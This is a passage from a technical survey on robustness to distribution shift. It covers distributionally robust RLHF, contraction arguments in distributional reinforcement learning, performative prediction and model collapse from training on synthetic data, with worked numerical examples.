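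With a KL ball, the adversary can only reweight existing comparisons. If 10% of the comparisons come from people who like long answers, a ball of radius 0.154 covers populations where they supply up to 30%. No radius covers a group that is missing from the data. A Wasserstein ball can cover new comparisons, but someone has to choose how far apart any two comparisons are. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, a radius of 0.05 lets the adversary flip 5% of the labels. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the chosen distance may not match what people consider similar. The Wasserstein penalty on policies had the same weakness with "safe" and "unsafe".

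Researchers also disagree about which part of the data to distrust. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) puts a TV ball around the distribution of prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes the prompts and responses are reliable and protects only against errors in the preference probabilities, arguing that more data won't remove the noise in human preferences. *TPO* (2026) combines shifts between groups of people, in prompts and in preferences in one objective. Each choice adds protection but somewhat lowers average performance if the shift never comes.

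*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* centers the ball on the learned reward instead, and measures distance with Wasserstein. For each prompt, the adversary can change the average rewards of the possible responses by a total of at most $\delta$. Because the center is a point mass, a KL ball would contain only the learned reward, as in the example at the start of this section, and a TV ball would allow errors of any size.

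Let $\pi_i$ be the policy's probability of response $i$, and $\hat r_i$ its proxy reward. Standard DRO maximizes the worst-case reward, which is

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i,$$

because the adversary does most damage by lowering the reward of the likeliest response. The new method, DRRO, instead minimizes the worst-case *regret* compared with the best policy for the altered rewards. To create regret, the adversary raises the reward of a response the policy neglects. The worst-case regret is

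$$\delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i .$$

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta=1$. DRO then gives the top two probability ½ each, regardless of which has the higher reward, while DRRO gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the proxy ranks responses correctly, DRRO's policy never has a lower true reward than DRO's. But as $\delta$ grows, both policies approach a uniform choice among all possible responses. For a language model, most of these are gibberish, so a large $\delta$ is useless in practice.

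There are too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm works with samples. It adds a bonus to the proxy reward of sampled responses that score well but the policy rarely produces. The budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, because the proxy is less reliable far from the responses it was trained on. The rest of the algorithm is GRPO, a common training method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

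The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on a proxy that agreed with a held-out reward model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows each method's highest improvement as measured by the held-out model, averaged over five runs. PPO is an older standard training method. The "hard" version of DRRO gives the whole bonus to one response in each group.

| Method | Held-out reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL from initial model |
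|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

DRO did much worse than training with no protection, which supports the argument that guarding against the worst-case reward is too cautious. The evidence for DRRO is weaker. Its hard version did worse than plain GRPO, so the gain depends on the details of the bonus and the budget. The results also rely on information that a developer with only the proxy would not have. The researchers used a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings, and the table reports each method at its best point according to the held-out model.

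## Whether repeated updating settles down

Many learners apply the same update repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result. For example, a bank may retrain its credit model every year on borrowers whose interest rates were set by last year's model. Whether the results settle down depends on whether the update shrinks differences or magnifies them.

A map $F$ is a *contraction* if it is Lipschitz with a constant $K<1$, so that $d(F(x),F(y))\le K\,d(x,y)$. Banach's fixed-point theorem says that on a complete space a contraction has exactly one fixed point $x^*$, and that repeating it from any start $x_0$ gives

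$$d(x_n,x^*)\le K^n\,d(x_0,x^*).$$

A space is *complete* if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Each update moves at most $K$ times as far as the one before, so the terms get arbitrarily close to one another, and in a complete space the sequence therefore has a limit. Halving is a contraction on the positive numbers, but it has no fixed point there because 0 is missing.

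If each round also adds an error of at most $e$, the long-run distance from $x^*$ is at most $e/(1-K)$. The bound for a controller that updates its beliefs with a slightly wrong model has this form. A belief update can be a contraction in one distance but not in another.

### Learning the distribution of returns

Reinforcement learning usually estimates the average *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards. *Distributional* reinforcement learning estimates the return's whole distribution, which also shows how likely a very bad outcome is. Under a fixed policy, the learner keeps one estimated distribution for each state. To update a state's estimate, the learner draws a reward and a next state, draws a return from the estimate for that next state, multiplies that return by the discount factor $\beta$ and adds the reward. The distribution of the result is the new estimate.

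*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) shows that this update is a contraction with $K=\beta$ if the distance between two sets of estimates is the largest $W_1$ distance between them at any state. We can use the same reward and next state for both sets, and couple their returns from that next state as closely as possible. Multiplying by $\beta$ then shrinks the gap between coupled returns, and adding the same reward doesn't change it.

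Suppose every reward is 0, $\beta=0.9$, and the initial estimate puts all probability on a return of 10. The updates move that return to 9, then 8.1, and to about 0.05 after 50 rounds. The $W_1$ distance to the true return of 0 falls by 10% per round, but the TV distance stays at 1 and KL stays infinite.

Noise in the rewards fixes this. If each reward includes independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and the initial estimate is again 10 away in $W_1$, the smoothing bound shows that the TV distance is at most about 0.02 after 50 rounds. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also bounds the TV error of estimated returns, under assumptions that include bounded reward densities.

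The update is no longer a contraction if the learner also chooses the action with the highest estimated average return. In an example from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, one action returns 0 and the other returns 1.01 or −0.99 with equal probability, so the second is slightly better. If the learner's estimate for the second action is too low by 0.02, it prefers the first. One update then gives the preceding state a return of 0 with certainty, which (without discounting) is at $W_1$ distance 1 from the truth, fifty times the original error. The next update corrects this error, but if the two actions tie exactly, some tie-breaking rules make the estimate alternate forever. The estimated average return still converges at the rate $\beta$, because switching between nearly equal actions barely changes it.

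### Fitting the distribution from samples

A learner usually sees one transition at a time, and minimizing $W_1$ from samples can give the wrong answer. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the learner picks the probability $\theta$ that minimizes the average $W_1$ distance between a single toss and its estimate. The distance is $1-\theta$ after heads and $\theta$ after tails, so the average is $0.6-0.2\theta$. This is lowest at $\theta=1$, so the learner concludes that the coin always lands heads. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, prove that larger samples don't remove the problem in general. At every sample size, there are coins for which the average gradient differs by at least 0.27 from the true gradient, which has size 1.

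The absolute value causes this. Minimizing an average absolute error leads to a median, and the median toss is heads, whereas minimizing a squared error leads to the mean. The *Cramér distance* squares the gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, instead of adding up the gap itself as $W_1$ does:

$$\ell_2(P,Q)=\left(\int (F_P(x)-F_Q(x))^2\,dx\right)^{1/2}.$$

Replacing $P$ with a sample adds a term to the average $\ell_2^2$ that doesn't depend on $Q$, so the same $Q$ still minimizes it. For the coin, the average is $(0.6-\theta)^2+0.24$, which is lowest at $\theta=0.6$. In a test on predicting a song's year, minimizing the Cramér distance gave a lower Wasserstein error than using samples to minimize the Wasserstein distance itself.

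C51, the algorithm from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos that made distributional learning popular, uses KL divergence. It puts probability on 51 fixed returns. After an update, most of the returns fall between these points, so C51 splits each one's probability between the two nearest points, then takes a gradient step to reduce the KL divergence from the result to the current estimate. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, the algorithm it modified.

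In *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) explain part of this success by showing that the update followed by the splitting is a contraction in the Cramér distance, with $K=\sqrt\beta$. This is why repeated updates settle down. They also show that the squared distance from the fixed point to the truth is at most the grid spacing divided by $1-\beta$. For C51's grid from −10 to 10 with $\beta=0.99$, that bound is 40, which is too loose to explain why the result is accurate, since the squared distance between any two distributions on the grid is at most 20. Their proof for learning from samples also replaces the KL step with a weighted average of the old and new estimates, and they left the KL version open.

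Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, instead fix the probabilities and move the points. With four equally likely points, the $W_1$ error is smallest when the points are at the 12.5th, 37.5th, 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles. *Quantile regression* finds these positions using one sample at a time. To find the 87.5th percentile, the learner moves its estimate up by 0.875 of a small step when a sample lies above it and down by 0.125 of a step when the sample lies below. These moves balance on average only when 87.5% of samples lie below the estimate.

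With this fitting step included, the update is a contraction in $W_\infty$, the largest difference between matching quantiles, but not in general in $W_1$. Repeated updates still converge in $W_1$, because $W_1$ is never larger than $W_\infty$. The method's median Atari score was 211% of the human baseline, 33 percentage points above C51's.

Returns can also have several coordinates, such as speed and safety. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) proves contraction in a Wasserstein distance, but its algorithm trains with the maximum mean discrepancy, an integral probability metric that is easier to estimate from samples.

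If a task has a fixed number of steps $H$, maximum likelihood gives a guarantee in TV without a contraction. Wu, Uehara and Sun (2023), in *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees*, fit the return distribution for the last step first and work backward. Adding a reward and averaging over next states can't increase TV, so the fitting errors at most add up. If the data cover the policy's behavior with constant $C$, and the fit at each step has a root mean square TV error of $\zeta$ on the data, the final error is at most $H\sqrt C\,\zeta$. With 20 steps, $C=4$ and $\zeta=0.005$, this is 0.2. The discounted case has no last step, so the errors could add up forever. For that case they use a contraction in an averaged Wasserstein distance, so their guarantee is no longer in TV.

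In a 20-step test, the total variation (TV) error at the first step was 0.04 for maximum likelihood with a mixture of bell curves, 0.07 for the fixed grid and 0.60 for quantile regression. The true returns were themselves a mixture of bell curves, which favored maximum likelihood. Quantile regression does badly partly because it is designed to keep the $W_1$ error small, and the TV error can still be large when the $W_1$ error is small.

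### Predictions that change their own data

The shifts in the two previous sections mostly had outside causes, but a deployed model can also change the data it later receives. If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data after a model with parameters $\theta$ goes into use. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is *stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged.

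They call $D$ *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if

$$W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert .$$

Two properties of the loss also matter, and both concern its slope in $\theta$. The slope changes by at most $b$ per unit of change in the data or the parameters (*smoothness*), and it rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of $\theta$ (*strong convexity*). Now change the deployed parameters by $\Delta$. The data move by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$ in $W_1$, so the average slope at the old optimum changes by at most $b\varepsilon\Delta$. The new optimum can be at most $b\varepsilon\Delta/\gamma$ away, because over that distance the slope rises enough to return to zero. Retraining is therefore a contraction if

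$$\frac{\varepsilon b}{\gamma}<1 .$$

Suppose a navigation service predicts a delay of $\theta$ minutes on a road. Drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, so the actual delay is $10-a\theta$ minutes (or 0 if that is negative). With loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, both $b$ and $\gamma$ are 1, and the sensitivity is $a$. Retraining sets the next prediction to the latest actual delay. The table starts from a prediction of 5 minutes.

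| Drivers' response $a$ | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | latest round | 7.50 | 6.25 | 6.88 | 6.56 | 6.67 |
| 1.2 | latest round | 4.00 | 5.20 | 3.76 | 5.49 | 7.36 |
| 1.2 | latest two rounds | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.84 | 4.34 | 4.54 |

With $a=0.5$ the predictions settle at 6.67. With $a=1.2$ there is a stable prediction at 4.55, but the swings around it grow by 20% per round until the predictions alternate between 0 and 10. Training on the latest two rounds together makes the predictions settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) likewise found smaller oscillations in a credit-scoring simulation when the model was trained each round on data from several earlier rounds.

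TV would be useless here, because any change in the prediction produces a different exact delay, at TV distance 1 from the old one.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining might not converge if any one of the three assumptions is violated. Without strong convexity, retraining can alternate between two extremes no matter how small $\varepsilon$ is. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still gives the theorem in this form.

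Retraining can also settle on a model with a high loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model's parameters are within $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the ones with the lowest loss after deployment, where $L$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant in the data. This distance can be large, as a variant of their coin example shows. Suppose two equally large groups of borrowers would both default half the time, but 80% of any difference the bank predicts between them comes true. Retraining multiplies the predicted difference by 0.8 each round, so it converges to predicting ½ for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.25. If the bank instead predicted certain default for one group and certain repayment for the other, their default rates would become 90% and 10%, and the error would fall to 0.10. Retraining has therefore converged to the predictions with the highest error. *Outside the Echo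 Chamber* (2021) proves more generally that this can happen. However, the low-error predictions would be terrible for the first group, so a low loss after deployment isn't always a good goal.

### Measuring sensitivity in chi-squared

Neural networks usually violate the strong convexity assumption, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters. It is often convex in the predictions, though. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore let the data depend on the prediction function $f$ and require

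$$\chi^2(D(f')\Vert D(f))\le\varepsilon\,\lVert f-f'\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert f-f'\rVert$ is the root mean square difference between predictions on the original data. Let $\gamma$ now be the strong convexity in the prediction, let $M$ be the largest slope of the loss in the prediction, and let $C$ limit how much deployment can reduce the weight of any part of the original data. If the set of available prediction functions is convex, retraining is a contraction when

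$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}<1 .$$

The proof has the same structure as the one for $W_1$, but it uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the change in the average slope. It therefore only requires the slope to be bounded, while the proof for $W_1$ requires the slope to change gradually with the data.

Mofakhami and colleagues give an example in which a small shift in $W_1$ isn't enough to make retraining settle down. The model predicts $kx/\varepsilon$ for input $x$, with $k$ between 1 and 3, and after deployment every input moves to $x=\varepsilon k$. The loss is lowest when the prediction is 3.75, so retraining picks the $k'$ for which $k'k=3.75$. If $k$ starts at 1.5, it alternates between 1.5 and 2.5 forever. The inputs move by only $\varepsilon$ in $W_1$, but the prediction function is so steep that the predictions change a lot.

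Using chi-squared requires that deployment produce no data outside the old support. This excludes the navigation example, and any applicant who reports a combination of features that nobody had before. Mofakhami and colleagues study a process that meets this requirement, in which a rejected applicant draws new features at random from the original population. If every applicant faces at least a probability $\delta$ of rejection, the contraction factor is $(1-\delta)/\delta$, which is below 1 only for $\delta>\tfrac12$. For neural networks, which don't form a convex set of functions, the theorem requires $\delta>\tfrac23$ and guarantees convergence only to a neighborhood of a stable model. A small network trained on credit data converged at $\delta=0.7$ and 0.9. But few lenders reject even their best applicants two thirds of the time, so the theorem covers only a narrow range of realistic cases.

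### Models trained on their own output

The web contains more and more text and images from generative models, and later models train on them. Suppose a model retrains only on its own output, with unlimited samples and a perfect fit. It reproduces itself exactly, so $K=1$ in every distance, and nothing moves it back toward the real data. If the samples are finite instead, each round of retraining adds sampling error, and these errors accumulate.

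*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that a normal distribution collapses to a point when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. With 100 samples per round, its average standard deviation falls by 0.25% per round, which leaves 8% after 1,000 rounds. The typical run collapses even though the variance estimate is correct on average in every round, because a few runs with a huge variance offset the rest in the average.

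Real data can prevent this. If each round trains on $\lambda$ synthetic samples for every real one, and the model fits the mixture perfectly, each round multiplies the difference between the model and the real distribution by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This holds in TV, $W_1$ and any other distance defined by test functions, so the choice of distance matters only when the fit is imperfect.

Bertrand and colleagues study imperfect fits. Their theorem measures convergence by the distance between parameters, and $W_1$ enters through $\varepsilon$, now the distance between the real data and the best model available. Let $\alpha$ be the curvature of the average log-likelihood at the best parameters, and suppose the curvature at each data point is Lipschitz in the data with constant $L$. Replacing real data with the best model's output then changes the average curvature by at most $L\varepsilon$. Retraining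 from nearby parameters converges to the best ones if

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12 .$$

Even with $\varepsilon=0$, this condition allows at most one synthetic sample for every two real ones. It is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary. In tests with one image model, retraining was stable up to $\lambda=1$ on small pictures of objects and below about $\lambda=0.5$ on faces. Training on synthetic images alone always made the models worse.

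*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a sharp criterion for repeated fitting of normal distributions. A simple calculation that assumes a perfect fit and no sampling error suggests why real data can become scarce without causing collapse. If the real share in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the initial error shrinks by a factor of $t+1$ after $t$ rounds and tends to zero. If the share is $1/(t+1)^2$, the error approaches half its initial size.

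Another approach is to filter the synthetic data with a verifier. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, until its images looked about as good as those of a model trained on the full dataset. But the paper's theory shows that retraining converges to the verifier's beliefs, so the improvement lasts only if the verifier is unbiased.

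People also filter synthetic data when they share the images they like best. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) shows that without real data, the model's probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. If those outputs had positive probability at the start, the model converges in TV to its original distribution restricted to them. If the best output is a single point with probability 0, the model can converge weakly to a point mass there, but its TV distance from that point mass stays at 1.

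*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyzes curation in TV, where people's choices reweight the model's output much as a likelihood reweights a prior. If people favor outputs in proportion to $e^{\tau r}$, with scores $r$ between −1 and 1, one round of curation is Lipschitz in TV with constant

$$2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}).$$

At $\tau=1$ the constant is 139. Even if preferences stay fixed, it guarantees a contraction only when synthetic data make up less than 0.7% of the training set. The real limit is probably much higher, because at $\tau=0$, where people choose at random and curation changes nothing, the formula gives 6 when the correct value is 1.
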